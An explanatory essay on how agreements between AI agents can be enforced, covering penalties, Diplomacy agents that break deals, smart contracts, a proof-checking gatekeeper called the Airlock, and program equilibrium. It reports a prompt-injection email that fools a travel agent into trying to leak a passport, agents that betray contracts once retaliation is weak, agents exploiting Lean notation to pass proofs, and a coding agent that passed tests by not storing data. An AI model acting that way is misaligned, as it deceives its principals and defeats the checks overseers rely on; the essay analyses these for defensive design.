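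Self-interested agents will not always leave when they should, however. Suppose both sides must decide at the same moment whether to withdraw, and the bakery thinks the café will withdraw with probability q because it may have found a cheaper supplier. If the bakery withdraws and the café stays, the bakery keeps €300. If both withdraw, their payments cancel and it gets the hotel's €400. If the bakery stays and the café withdraws, it gets €400 from the hotel and €100 from the café. If both stay, it gets €250. Withdrawing is better when

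300(1 − q) + 400q > 250(1 − q) + 500q,

which simplifies to q < 1/3. A bakery that thinks the café is more likely than that to leave will wait for the café to do so, and if the café reasons in the same way, the two may stay in a contract that both want to end.

Sandholm and Lesser show that, even with this kind of waiting, levelled commitment can raise both sides' expected payoffs and make possible some deals that neither side would accept if it could never leave. Their model assumes two parties who care only about expected money and whose outside offers arrive independently of each other. Not every withdrawal is necessarily beneficial overall, since the side that leaves may gain less than the other loses.

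Levelled commitment also settles whether paying counts as keeping the contract, a question on which lawyers and language models disagreed. A bakery that pays €100 and leaves has complied, and it breaches the contract only if it neither delivers nor pays.

### Contracts between learning agents

The programs in these models reason about payoffs that somebody has written down. Many AI agents instead learn by reinforcement, trying actions and gradually doing more of whatever earns a numerical reward. When several selfish agents learn this way in a social dilemma, they tend to learn to cheat. *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* (2022), by Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, adds a stage before play in which one agent proposes a contract and the others accept or reject it. The contract is a formula for transferring reward between agents according to what happens.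 In the paper's prisoner's dilemma, a transfer of 1.5 is enough to make cooperation the more rewarding choice.

The main theorem is stronger in one respect than that of Tewolde and colleagues. If the agents can write a sufficiently wide range of contracts and can detect deviations, every subgame perfect equilibrium produces the largest possible total reward, so mutual cheating is no longer an equilibrium. For example, if the café in the bread game makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, the bakery will accept anything that gives it more than the 1 it gets without a contract. The café keeps the rest, so it wants the total to be as large as possible.

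The café could propose the transfer of 1.5 together with a signing fee of 0.9, which the bakery owes whatever happens next. Both sides then cooperate, and the café gets 2.9 while the bakery gets 1.1. The contract is efficient but hardly fair, and the café's advantage comes entirely from making the offer.

Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell also found that standard learning algorithms learned the jointly best behaviour once they could make contracts. The tests, which the team extended in *Formal contracts mitigate social dilemmas in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Haupt, Christoffersen and Damani, 2024), included simple one-move games and simulations of traffic, pollution and a shared natural resource. An agent in this framework can take any action, but it cannot break a contract because the software then moves the reward automatically. Outside a simulation, a bakery that would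 cheat over bread might also refuse to pay the 1.5, so somebody has to hold a deposit or be able to collect the debt.

### Sanctions in Diplomacy

Diplomacy has no such collector, which makes it a harder test. Researchers have sometimes avoided this difficulty by making deals binding. In a 2017 competition for Diplomacy programs, described in *Agent Madoff* (Tan, 2019), the software that moved the pieces always obeyed the deals that the negotiating programs had made. *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods* (Kramár, Eccles and colleagues, 2022), a DeepMind study, let agents break their deals and measured what it took to stop them. Unlike Meta's Cicero, which came out the same year, its agents exchanged formal contracts instead of using language.

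A contract restricted the moves each side could make in the coming turn, and any move outside those limits was a breach. The team tried two kinds. In a peace contract, both sides agreed not to move into each other's territory or help anyone else do so. In the other kind, each side committed to an exact move for each of its pieces. To find good contracts of this second kind, an agent simulated how the next turn might go with and without various deals, and looked for the one that maximized the product of the two sides' gains. This is the Nash bargaining solution, a standard way of dividing the benefits of an agreement.

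Negotiation greatly helped agents that always kept their contracts. Compared with otherwise identical agents that could not communicate, they won up to 2.49 times as often with the detailed contracts and up to 56% more often with peace contracts.

Kramár and colleagues then introduced agents that cheated. A Simple Deviator negotiated as before and then chose its moves as if it had agreed to nothing. A Conditional Deviator assumed that its partner would keep the contract, estimated the value of its own best move with and without the contract's restrictions, and broke the contract whenever breaking it looked better. Agents that always kept their word were easy to exploit, and Conditional Deviators won two to three times as often as they did.

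The team tried two defences. Binary Negotiators refused to make any further deals with an agent that had broken one with them. This greatly reduced the deviators' advantage, but deviators could still come out ahead when few players used it. Sanctioning Agents went further. An ordinary agent picks the move that maximises its own chance of winning, V_own. After a breach, a Sanctioning Agent picked the move that maximised

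V_own − αV_deviator,

with α set to 1, so that it cared as much about hurting the deviator as about helping itself. It kept its own contracts throughout. When most of the players were Sanctioning Agents, Conditional Deviators won much less often than they did.

Conditional Deviators were easy to counter because they broke contracts for the slightest gain and so provoked retaliation early. Kramár and colleagues therefore built a Learned Deviator that kept every contract until the immediate gain from cheating rose above one threshold and the other players' ability to retaliate fell below another. The team searched for the most profitable pair of thresholds against six Sanctioning Agents, playing more than 40,000 games for each pair.

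| | Peace contracts | Contracts on exact moves |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts the Learned Deviator kept | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Its advantage in win rate over Sanctioning Agents | 1.7% | 1.0% |
| Average turn of its first breach | 82 | 93 |
| Average length of games with a breach | 101 turns | 110 turns |

The Learned Deviator had no preference for honesty, yet it kept almost all its contracts because the other players would have punished frequent cheating enough to leave it worse off. This is the best evidence from that period for the incentive view. It broke the rest of its contracts when little of the game was left and its victims were too weak to respond. It won about 53% of the games in which it broke a contract, though part of that success must come from waiting until it was already strong.

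Imposing sanctions hurt an agent's own chances because it left fewer moves for winning, and the harm grew with the number of deviators. Each agent would therefore rather leave the punishing to others. Kramár and colleagues found that a population of Sanctioning Agents was close to an equilibrium but not at one, so agents that kept learning might stop punishing or start cheating. A side payment avoids this problem because the victim of a breach receives money for enforcing the contract.

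The experiment also made breaches easy to recognise. Each contract covered one turn, all moves became public, and a program could check whether a move belonged to the permitted set. No player could claim that a breach was accidental or dispute what the contract meant.

### Who establishes the breach

Outside such games, critics of this approach object that a penalty works only if somebody can establish that a breach took place. Raising the penalty makes up for missed breaches, but it cannot make up for false accusations. Suppose the café has paid, and an arbiter orders the bakery to pay t with probability p if it cheated and with probability f if it delivered. Delivering is better when 2 − ft > 3 − pt, that is, when

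(p − f)t > 1.

With p = 0.5 and f = 0.3, the penalty has to exceed 5. At that level, an honest bakery loses an average of 1.5 a week to mistaken rulings and is left with 0.5. It would get 1 without a contract, so honest bakeries would stop signing. An arbiter could plausibly make many false accusations. In *Should I Trust You?*, Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked a small language model which messages in Diplomacy were deceptive, and it flagged nearly half of the messages.

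Supporters of incentives can reply that some of these mechanisms need no arbiter. The café knows whether the bread arrived, and it can take next month's order elsewhere without proving anything. With a withdrawal price, the parties only have to establish whether the bakery delivered or paid, not why it failed to deliver. They can also tie penalties to facts that are easy to check, such as whether a bank transfer was made or how many loaves arrived.

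These replies work best when the café and the bakery expect to trade for a long time. Between strangers, the café's private knowledge is less useful. Tewolde and colleagues note that a reputation system requires all the other players to correctly judge a dispute between two players. A café that can collect €50 for every late delivery also has an incentive to report that the bread was late even when it was on time.

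## The case for making breach impossible

Penalties and lost business come only after a breach. Advocates of technical enforcement want to check each action before the agent carries it out and block any that would break the agreement. It then matters much less whether the agent is honest, selfish or confused.

Money is also a poor remedy for some harms. If a travel agency's AI agent sends a copy of a customer's passport to a thief, the agency can pay damages but cannot get the information back. Liability also falls on the agency, not the agent, so it does little to stop an agent that is already following instructions somebody hid in an email, an attack known as prompt injection.

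### Smart contracts and escrow

The smart contract, a program that carries out the terms of an agreement automatically, is an early form of this idea. Szabo (1997) argued in *Formalizing and Securing Relationships on Public Networks* that cryptography and other security mechanisms could protect many relationships from breach if the parties could specify those relationships as an algorithm. The vending machine, which releases a drink when it receives the coins, is an everyday precursor. Smart contracts now usually run on blockchains, ledgers that many computers maintain jointly so that no single party can alter the records.

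In *The Agent Economy*, Xu (2026) gives an example in which one agent hires another to perform a computation. The hiring agent deposits the payment with a smart contract, which holds it in escrow so that neither side can take it. The other agent does the work and submits a cryptographic proof that it has finished. The contract then verifies the proof and releases the payment.

Suppose the café in the earlier bread game puts its €250 in escrow, and the program pays the bakery if the bread arrives and refunds the café if it doesn't. Neither side can then cheat the other. Each side gets 2 if the bakery delivers and 1 if it doesn't, so the bakery delivers even in week four, when it has no future business to lose.

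The difficulty is that the program has to know whether the bread arrived. As Ethereum's developer page *Oracles* explains, a smart contract cannot by default access information from outside the blockchain. It needs an oracle, a service that supplies outside data, which for the café could be a scanner at the door. Suppose the scanner misses a real delivery with probability f, and registers empty crates as bread with probability g. The bakery can expect 2(1 − f) from delivering and 3g + (1 − g) = 1 + 2g from sending empty crates. Delivering is better when

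f + g < 1/2.

Even a fairly bad scanner gives the bakery enough reason to deliver. But if the scanner makes any errors of the second kind, cheating is possible, and escrow only discourages it. The economist Gans similarly argues that smart contracts must still account for the incentives of the people bound by them, although they can improve those incentives by using easily verified facts. Xu's example avoids the problem because the work is a computation, which a program can verify directly.

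Automating these agreements does not keep them out of court. DiMatteo and Poncibó conclude in *Quandary of Smart Contracts and Remedies* that contract law still determines whether the terms are lawful and enforceable, so later legal claims remain likely.

### A proof with every action

Ciliberto and colleagues want to enforce agreements about actions agents take through ordinary software, such as paying, booking and sending documents. Their gatekeeping program, the Airlock, sits between the agent and its tools.

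The parties first write a contract in a formal language. It contains clauses that must hold at every moment, a goal the agent must prove it has reached before payment is released, and rules for ending the contract otherwise, such as a refund at a deadline. Before signing, both sides use remote attestation to check which software the Airlock is running. The computer's hardware provides evidence of which program it is, so it matters little who owns the computer. The Airlock then takes custody of whatever the contract protects, such as money or documents. The agent runs inside the Airlock and can affect the outside world only through the tools the contract lists.

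Each time the agent requests a tool, it submits a proof that the action complies with every clause. The proof is a mathematical argument written in Lean, a language in which a small program can check every step. If the checker accepts the proof, the Airlock carries out the action. If not, the agent receives an error message and can try something else. Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, so the Airlock can stay simple while the agent does the difficult part. The agent can change its plans at any time because each proof covers a single action.

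The Airlock itself writes the statement that the agent has to prove. Let C(s) mean that the state s satisfies every clause, and let v be the part of the state that the agent can see. Each tool comes with a model, which describes every state that could arise while the tool is running. The agent must prove that

C(s′) holds for every s′ that the model allows from any s that fits v and satisfies C.

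The action must be safe in every situation the agent cannot rule out, whatever the outside world does in response. The agent must also show that the model covers the action, because an action with no listed outcomes would otherwise pass automatically.

The world can change while the agent is looking for a proof, so the Airlock runs a control routine between actions. This routine watches the state, and can correct a problem or end the contract. Suppose a company gives an agent €1,000 to run cloud-computing jobs that cost €10 a minute and take five minutes to shut down. A rule that stopped the jobs when the bill reached €1,000 would overspend by €50. The clause should instead require

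b + rh ≤ B,

where b is the bill so far, r the cost per minute, h the time needed for shutdown and B the budget. The control routine must then begin the shutdown by the time the bill reaches €950, and no action by the agent can use up the reserve.

### The travel contract

In the main example, the family's agent hires the agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and obtain a visa. The contract has three clauses. Spending commitments, including fees, must never exceed €2,000. The passport may go only to the designated consulate. Every hotel the agency's agent books must have a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10. An AI model produces this rating by judging photos and reviews, using a prompt both sides fixed at signing.

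The Airlock holds the passport and a separate €300 in escrow for the agency. It releases the €300 when the agent proves that it has booked all three nights and that the consulate has granted the visa. If the consulate refuses the visa, or 30 days pass, the family gets the €300 back.

The agent asks for Hotel Aurora's rating and receives an 8. It then asks to book the first night for at most €900. It hasn't committed any money yet, so it has to prove that 0 + 900 ≤ 2,000. It also has to prove that 8 ≥ 7 and that a booking does not send the passport anywhere. The checker accepts the proof and the Airlock books the room, leaving €1,100 for the other two nights.

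Next, the agent downloads its email and finds a message, apparently from the visa office, asking for the passport at an unfamiliar address. The agent is fooled and tries to send the passport there. But the address is not the consulate's, so the statement the agent has to prove is false and it cannot produce a valid proof. The Airlock blocks the action without having to recognise the message as an attack. The agent cannot paste the passport into another message either, because it never receives the contents.

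The same check protects the family against a conflict of interest. When the agent tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission, the Airlock blocks the booking because the hotel has no qualifying rating. The agent also cannot collect the €300 while the visa is still pending. Once the agent can prove that the trip is arranged, the Airlock pays without needing the family's approval. This protects the agency, because the family cannot withhold the fee by inventing a complaint.

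### What the theorem leaves to trust

Ciliberto and colleagues prove by induction that the clauses hold from the start of the contract until it closes, even if the agent is malicious. The control routine starts the contract only in a state that satisfies the clauses, and each later step, whether by the agent or by the control routine, comes with a proof that it preserves them. They also prove that the Airlock starts to release the payment only if the agent has reached the goal, and that if a contract has a deadline, settlement or termination begins by the deadline.

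None of the theorem's seven assumptions requires the agent to be honest or competent. They concern the system around it, and each could fail in the travel contract:

| Assumption | A way it could fail |
|---|---|
| The checker accepts only valid proofs | A bug lets through a false proof that a booking fits the budget |
| The Airlock runs as designed, and the agent cannot get around it (two assumptions) | The agent obtains the payment password and books directly |
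| The tool models cover every possible effect | A booking adds a fee that the model omits |
| The control routine starts the contract properly and keeps it within its clauses | The contract starts with money already overcommitted |
| The records match the world | A hotel confirms a room and then gives it to somebody else |
| The clauses capture the protection the parties want | The hotels are in the wrong town |

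The checker is the easiest of these to examine because it is small, but it also has to check the right statement. Ciliberto and colleagues cite a case in which AI agents exploited changes of notation in a system for submitting Lean proofs. An agent that can redefine "within budget" to mean "true" can prove that any booking is within budget. The Airlock therefore constructs the statement itself instead of accepting the agent's wording.

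Both sides also need to know that the Airlock's software is really running. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* describes a working system for OpenClaw agents in which secure hardware signs evidence that a particular open-source safeguard ran before the agent responded. This evidence shows which code ran, but someone still has to verify that the code is correct.

Matching the records to the world is harder because it depends on outside companies. For payments, the Airlock writes each spending limit in a ledger before it sends the instruction to the payment provider. For every payment, this should ensure that

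amount charged ≤ limit sent to the provider ≤ amount in the ledger.

The payments add up to no more than the ledger's total, which the contract keeps below €2,000. The developers can prove that their own software keeps the ledger under that limit, but keeping the payments within the ledger's total depends on the provider enforcing its limits. Hotel bookings have a similar weak point, because the Airlock can verify that a confirmation is authentic but can't make the hotel keep the room free.

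Liability therefore still matters for these remaining assumptions. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest that, before signing, the parties record who is responsible for each one and what happens if it fails. *PACT* (Sharma, 2026), a draft technical specification for contracts between agents, starts from liability and requires every contract to include signed terms on who is financially liable if an agent does not deliver the result.

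### Forbidden acts and promised acts

Computer scientists call a guarantee that something bad never happens a safety property, and a guarantee that something good eventually happens a liveness property. The theorem guarantees safety, but the only action it guarantees is the start of a settlement or termination by the deadline. An agent that books nothing for 30 days keeps all three clauses, and the family gets its €300 back but has no trip.

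The same limit applies to any promise to act, so withholding the café's payment cannot make the bakery bake. If the café would lose €600 in sales without the bread, a €250 refund won't cover the loss, and the café will want the bakery to put down a deposit as well. But a deposit works by making breach expensive, so technical enforcement can only supplement incentives for promises of this kind.

### Fixed rules as an alternative

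Many systems control agents without proofs, by permitting or refusing each action according to rules written in advance. According to Ciliberto and colleagues, CaMeL keeps an agent's planning separate from untrusted data and restricts what its tools can do, Progent limits the agent's privileges, and FORGE applies rules to the history of its actions. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts*, Bhardwaj (2026) describes Agent-C, which enforces the order of actions, for example by making an agent authenticate before it opens any records. Systems like these can also constrain a malicious agent.

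However, whoever writes the rules must work out in advance which actions are safe. A limit of €600 a night would keep a three-night trip within €2,000, but it would also rule out paying €900 for the first night and €500 for each of the other two, which comes to only €1,900. The Airlock would allow this. Ciliberto and colleagues prove that no safe rule can allow an action that their proof requirement excludes, given the same tool models and the same view of the state.

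For this budget, though, a better rule is easy to write. A program could keep a running total and refuse any booking that would take it above €2,000, so the travel contract does not show that agents need to supply proofs. Proofs help more when the right rule is easy to get wrong, as in the cloud-computing example, or when no program could decide every case but an agent can still prove that its own action is safe.

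Rule-based and monitoring systems also have more practical evidence behind them. Bhardwaj's system checks an agent's behaviour as it runs and tries to correct it after minor violations. In 1,980 test sessions with seven models, compliance with its strict constraints ranged from 88% to 100%, and the checks took less than ten milliseconds per action. The lowest rate would be alarming for a clause about passports, but Ciliberto and colleagues report no comparable test. It is therefore unknown how often an agent in the Airlock would succeed in arranging a trip, and the safety theorem doesn't settle this because a system that refused every booking would also satisfy it.

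### Enforcing the wrong agreement

Critics of formal contracts worry most about the last assumption in the table. A travel contract might require a flight and a hotel without requiring their dates to match, and the Airlock would then enforce the contract even if the trip was useless. The example contract's goal formula also requires a hotel on each of three nights without specifying where, and no clause makes the agent wait for the visa before it books. If the consulate refuses the visa after the agent has committed €1,900 to hotels, the family recovers the escrow but may still owe the €1,900.

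Better proofs do not help with this. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) write from experience at a software verification company that specification becomes the bottleneck as proofs become easier to produce. Agents can also find gaps in a specification that people would not think of. In *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards*, Lorica (2026) recalls a coding agent that made a database six times faster by no longer storing the data, yet the database still passed its tests.

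Ciliberto and colleagues propose using AI models to draft the clauses, explain them in ordinary language and search for outcomes that comply with them but are plainly unwanted. A family that saw a sample trip with hotels in three different towns would notice what the clauses had left out. Expert-reviewed templates could cover common deals. These precautions are sensible, but nobody has yet tested them with the Airlock, and a family can correct only the gaps it is shown.

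An automatic contract also leaves less room for exceptions than one carried out by people. *The Law and Legality of Smart Contracts* observes that automation secures performance "for better or worse" because it removes human discretion. If a flood closes the bakery, a café owner might agree to take the bread on Monday, but the program will refund the money on Saturday night. The parties could add a clause that lets them extend the deadline by mutual consent, or a withdrawal price like the one in Sandholm and Lesser's contracts, but they have to anticipate the need when they write the contract.

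### Clauses that need judgement

The contract uses a model to rate hotels because no formula can determine whether a hotel suits a family. The theorem guarantees only that the model rated each hotel at least 7. If the agency writes a hotel's description to get a high rating, the family can end up in a bad hotel without any breach of the contract.

Fixing the model and the prompt in advance prevents some of this. In the example, the agent gets a 5 for the hotel that pays a commission and gets the same 5 when it asks again, because the Airlock keeps the first answer. If the model instead gave a fresh answer each time, with a 10% chance of wrongly passing a bad hotel, the probability of at least one pass in ten attempts would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Keeping the first answer stops the agent from retrying a single hotel, but an agency with ten bad partner hotels could submit them all and have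 the same 65% chance that at least one passes, if the errors are independent. The contract should therefore also limit the number of hotels the agent may submit. The reliability of language models as judges matters as much here as in a dispute after a breach.

Matsakis (2026), in *'Trust but verify'; or, 'the correctness ratchet'*, uses a looser method for software requirements that a program cannot check. The agent judges whether a requirement is met and records its reasons and the information it used. A program then checks that the record exists and the information is accurate, and other agents can review the reasoning later. For a hotel, this would leave a useful record for a dispute, but the review might come after the family had arrived.

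### The cost of proofs, and contracts with several agents

Demanding a proof for every action could make an agent slow or leave it stuck. No general procedure can settle every statement that a contract might require, and a proof that arrives too late is useless because the state may have changed. This objection is much weaker than it would have been a few years ago. Matsakis describes current models as adept at proving theorems in Lean, and most of the proofs in the travel contract are simple arithmetic. An agent can also hand a difficult proof to a specialised system, since the checker accepts a valid proof from any source. If the agent fails to find a proof, the family loses a booking, but its passport is not endangered. Even so, Ciliberto and colleagues leave to future evaluation the time and resources needed to find proofs and write the contracts.

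A more basic limit is that their construction so far covers only one acting agent under one contract. That is enough when the family deposits everything at the start and only the agency's agent has work to do. But two AI negotiators often owe each other a series of actions, and either may hire others. If the agency's agent hires a visa specialist that has its own agent, the family will want the passport rule to bind that agent too. Ciliberto and colleagues leave subcontracts, and several agents acting on shared resources, to a second paper. Sharma's specification does extend through a chain of subcontractors, but it passes along only liability, which can compensate the family after a passport leak without preventing it.

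## The case for letting agents read each other's decision rules

A bakery profits from being honest only if the café can tell that it is honest before paying. Judging a person's honesty means judging their character, but a software agent acts on a program or a set of written instructions, which its owner could publish. Each side could then check a promise such as "I will cooperate if you do" before either acts. Advocates of mutual transparency hope that this would let strangers who meet only once cooperate without deposits or penalties.

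### Programs that cooperate with their copies

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, gave the idea its standard form. Each side submits a program to choose its action, and each program can read the other. The two programs are in program equilibrium if neither side could do better by submitting a different one while the other side keeps its own. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011), in an article also titled *Program equilibrium*, credit the idea to a 1988 article by Howard.

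Take the one-week bread game, which pays each side 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both cheat, or 3 to a lone cheat and 0 to its victim. Suppose both submit this program:

*If the other program is identical to this one, cooperate. Otherwise, cheat.*

The texts match, so both cooperate and get 2. If the bakery submits anything else, the texts differ, the café's program cheats, and the bakery gets at most 1. In the ordinary game, by contrast, the bakery could switch to cheating without changing the café's action.

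Tennenholtz proved a general version of this result. The players can reach any combination of payoffs that their strategies allow, as long as each player gets at least the lowest payoff the others can force on it, which is 1 in the bread game. That includes some unfair bargains. If the café always pays and the bakery delivers 60% of the time, the café gets 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 and the bakery gets 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 3 = 2.4. Two programs that follow this pattern with each other and cheat everyone else are in equilibrium, and so are two programs that always cheat.

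Cooperation that depends on an exact match is also fragile. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, points out that adding a comment to one copy makes the other copy cheat, even though the comment doesn't affect how the program runs. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, imagine two communities that each write their own version of the program and then cheat each other. The café and the bakery could agree to download the same standard program, but their cooperation would end as soon as one of them installed an update.

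### Two rules that wait for each other

A better program would respond to what the other program does, however that program is worded. The café's rule might be "pay if the bakery's program would deliver", and the bakery's might be "deliver if the café's program would pay". The café's program can run the bakery's program to find out what it will do. But the bakery's program starts by running the café's, which runs the bakery's again, so neither reaches a decision.

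Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, avoided this by having programs prove things about each other instead of running each other. Their program FairBot cooperates if it can prove, in a formal system such as ordinary arithmetic, that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise cheats. As long as the system proves only true statements, no program can exploit FairBot, because it cooperates only with programs that will cooperate with it.

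Two FairBots will cooperate with each other, although the arrangement seems circular because each needs a proof that the other will cooperate. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) explains this using Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. Let P be the statement that both FairBots cooperate. If P has a proof, both programs will find it and cooperate, so P is true. The formal system can therefore prove "if P is provable, then P is true" by reasoning about the programs' code. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove such a statement can also prove P itself. Both FairBots therefore find a proof of P and cooperate.

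A real program has to stop searching for a proof at some point, but two FairBots still cooperate if the limit on proof length is high enough. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) confirm this in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*. They rebuilt the theory of such length-limited programs in Lean, the language that the Airlock uses for its proofs. Language models wrote most of the approximately 159,000 lines, and Lean has checked all of them.

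If two programs each cooperate by default and cheat only when they can prove that the other will cheat, they end up cheating each other, even though this rule sounds more trusting than FairBot's. This happens because Löb's theorem now applies to the statement that both cheat.

Duclaux and colleagues also solved the open problem of what happens when the trusting program meets FairBot. In their system, swapping "cooperate" and "cheat" throughout a proof produces another valid proof of the same length. The two programs are mirror images under this swap, so either both find their proofs or neither does. If both did, FairBot would cooperate and the trusting program would cheat it, which is impossible because FairBot cannot be exploited. So both searches fail, and FairBot cheats by default while the trusting program cooperates by default, even though each would have cooperated with a program that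 always cooperates.

Proving anything about the agents people actually use is much harder. Cooper and colleagues warn that proofs about the output of a large neural network may be difficult or impossible to find, and Lin and colleagues note that no procedure can verify the behaviour of every possible program. Even short programs have proved hard to analyse. Glass (2026) recounts in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* a 2013 tournament in which arbitrary programs received each other's source code. Attempts at analysis went so badly that the top three programs were ones that ignored the code and acted at random.

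### Simulation with a small chance of trust

In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) proposes a program that also runs the other program, but uses chance to stop the regress. With a small probability ε, it cooperates without looking at the other program. Otherwise, it simulates how the other program would play against it and copies that move.

Suppose both sides submit this program with ε = 0.05. The café's program has a 5% chance of cooperating immediately. Otherwise it runs the bakery's program, which also has a 5% chance of cooperating immediately and otherwise runs the café's program again. The chain has a 5% chance of ending at each level, so it lasts 1/0.05 = 20 levels on average, and the chance that it lasts more than 100 levels is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. The last level returns "cooperate" and every level above copies that answer, so both sides always cooperate and get 2.

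Now suppose that the bakery submits a program that always cheats. In 5% of cases the café's program cooperates without looking, and the bakery gets 3. In the other 95%, the café's program runs the bakery's program, finds that it cheats, and cheats too, so the bakery gets 1. The bakery's expected payoff is

0.05 × 3 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.1,

compared with 2 for cooperating.

Cheating only occasionally does not help either. In this game, cheating always gains the bakery 1, and it loses 2 whenever the café cheats. If the bakery cheats with probability x, the café cheats with probability 0.95x, so the bakery can expect

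2 + x − 2(0.95x) = 2 − 0.9x.

Any cheating therefore lowers the bakery's payoff. The same is true for any ε below one half. This protection slightly lowers the café's payoff against a bakery that always cheats, to 0.95 on average instead of the 1 it would get by cheating every time.

The program is only a few lines long, but it could take a long time to run, according to the forum post *A failed solution to open-source game theory*. A smaller ε makes it slower, because the average number of levels is 1/ε.

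Adding a third party is harder still. Suppose the café's program has to run both the bakery's and a haulier's, and each of those has to run two programs in turn. With ε = 0.05, each run starts an average of 2 × 0.95 = 1.9 new ones, so the number of runs tends to grow. If s is the probability that the process ever stops, then

s = 0.05 + 0.95s²,

and the relevant solution is s = 0.05/0.95, only about 5%. Cooper and colleagues have extended the simulation approach to three or more players, but without a shared source of random numbers it cannot achieve everything that exact-copy programs can.

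The payoff an agent loses by reading the other program must also be almost zero. Suppose running the bakery's program lowers the café's payoff by 0.01, and the bakery's program copies whatever the café does. The café then does better to submit a program that always cooperates, because it gets 2 instead of 1.99. But once the café stops checking, the bakery can get 3 by cheating. So if checking lowers payoffs at all, two programs that always check each other are no longer in equilibrium.

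### Language models as readers of code

A language model can read a program and estimate what it will do without running it or proving anything about it. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested this on 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The models predicted whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was correct on 88% of the programs after the researchers removed the comments and disguised the program names. It was correct on 84% when they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string.

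That would be accurate enough to make honesty more profitable than opportunism in the earlier calculation about translucency. If the errors fell equally on both kinds of bakery, the café would refuse 88% of opportunists and 12% of honest bakeries. Honesty is more profitable when the café refuses more than (1 + 0.12)/2, or 56%, of the opportunists. The models are now old, and current ones probably read code better. But the programs came from a public library, and nobody had written them to mislead a reader.

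Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents built on the open-weight model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. Each pair met ten times. A program could read its opponent's code while running, and each agent saw its opponent's code from the previous meeting before rewriting its own. Some agents were told only to maximise their score. Others had to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and a third group was allowed to mislead opponents through their code.

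Only the deceptive agents often wrote code designed mainly to mislead, according to a language model that classified the programs, but this did not help them outscore their opponents by much. The cooperative agents lost some points to the other two groups but defended themselves fairly well, often by adding countermeasures against tactics they had seen in the opponent's code.

The programs read each other's code most in the first meeting and much less after that. In the prisoner's dilemma, the programs became simpler over time as the agents settled on variants of tit for tat, which begins by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. The agents still reacted to each other, but by studying the previous program and the results before writing the next one. This was possible because they met repeatedly, so the experiment is weaker evidence about strangers who deal only once.

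Transparency also did not guarantee that cooperative agents would win. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used the scores to simulate a population in which the more successful types spread. In the prisoner's dilemma, either cooperative or deceptive agents could come to dominate. In a second game, where players collect coins on a grid and can hurt each other by taking coins of the other's colour, agents that cared only about their own score came to dominate.

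### How much each side needs to see

The café will rarely have the bakery's complete code. It might know only which company built the agent, or how the agent answered some test questions. Duclaux and colleagues therefore studied programs that receive a signal about their opponent instead of its complete code.

They used a library of eight programs, including FairBot and programs that always cooperate or always cheat. They measured transparency as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the signal removes, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). Each program also had a caution level. At 0.8, it cooperated only if the signal implied at least an 80% chance that its opponent was a program it would cooperate with.

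Cooperation appeared suddenly as transparency rose. At a caution of 0.8, with signals based on how programs behave, both programs cheated in every equilibrium when transparency was 0.47. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and in simulations where more successful programs spread, every population ended up cooperating. Less cautious programs needed less transparency. The threshold was 0.14 at a caution of 0.5, while programs that insisted on certainty needed complete transparency.

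These numbers apply to eight small programs and one set of payoffs. They also depend on a convention about an unsolved problem in logic, namely how long a proof must be to show that another proof search failed. Under the opposite convention, high transparency still led to cooperation, but without a single threshold. Still, the result suggests that the café may not need to know everything about the bakery's agent, as long as it knows the relevant parts.

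### Strategies in plain English

Glass argues that if a language model will read the program and summarise its strategy, the code is unnecessary, because the parties can publish the strategy itself in ordinary language. In the Open-Strategy Dictator Game, the dictator has a sum of 60 and either shares it equally with the recipient or takes it all. Each player has already published a short text explaining how it decides when it is the dictator, and the decision may depend on the recipient's text. A language model, here Claude Opus 4.6, reads both texts and follows the dictator's to make the decision.

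Glass entered nine strategies, some a single sentence long. Each strategy faced every other strategy in both roles and also faced a copy of itself, for a total of 81 decisions.

| Strategy | When it shares | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror | The recipient would share with it | 59.06 |
| Cooperation coalition | The recipient cooperates, but only with others that cooperate | 59.01 |
| Chivalry | The recipient would share with a player that always shares | 57.65 |
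| Conditional cooperator | The recipient shares with those that reciprocate and not with others | 56.30 |
| Anti-exploiter | The recipient seems kind or cooperative | 55.62 |
| Universalizability | Copies of the recipient would share with one another | 55.62 |
| Intelligence | The recipient's decision depends in a non-trivial way on whom it faces | 52.86 |
| Generous | Always | 48.08 |
| Selfish | Never | 40.43 |

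An amount of money v is scored as ln(1 + v), so each extra unit adds less than the one before. Sharing gives each player ln 31, about 3.43, while taking gives the dictator ln 61, about 4.11, and the recipient nothing. Sharing therefore lowers the dictator's score by only 0.68 and raises the recipient's by 3.43. A strategy gains overall if sharing with five extra players leads one more to share with it.

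Selfish came last because only Generous shared with it. Generous did badly because four strategies took from it, including two that otherwise favoured cooperation. For every strategy except Mirror, Cooperation coalition and Chivalry, some other strategy did at least as well against every opponent. These three all make sharing depend on how the recipient treats others.

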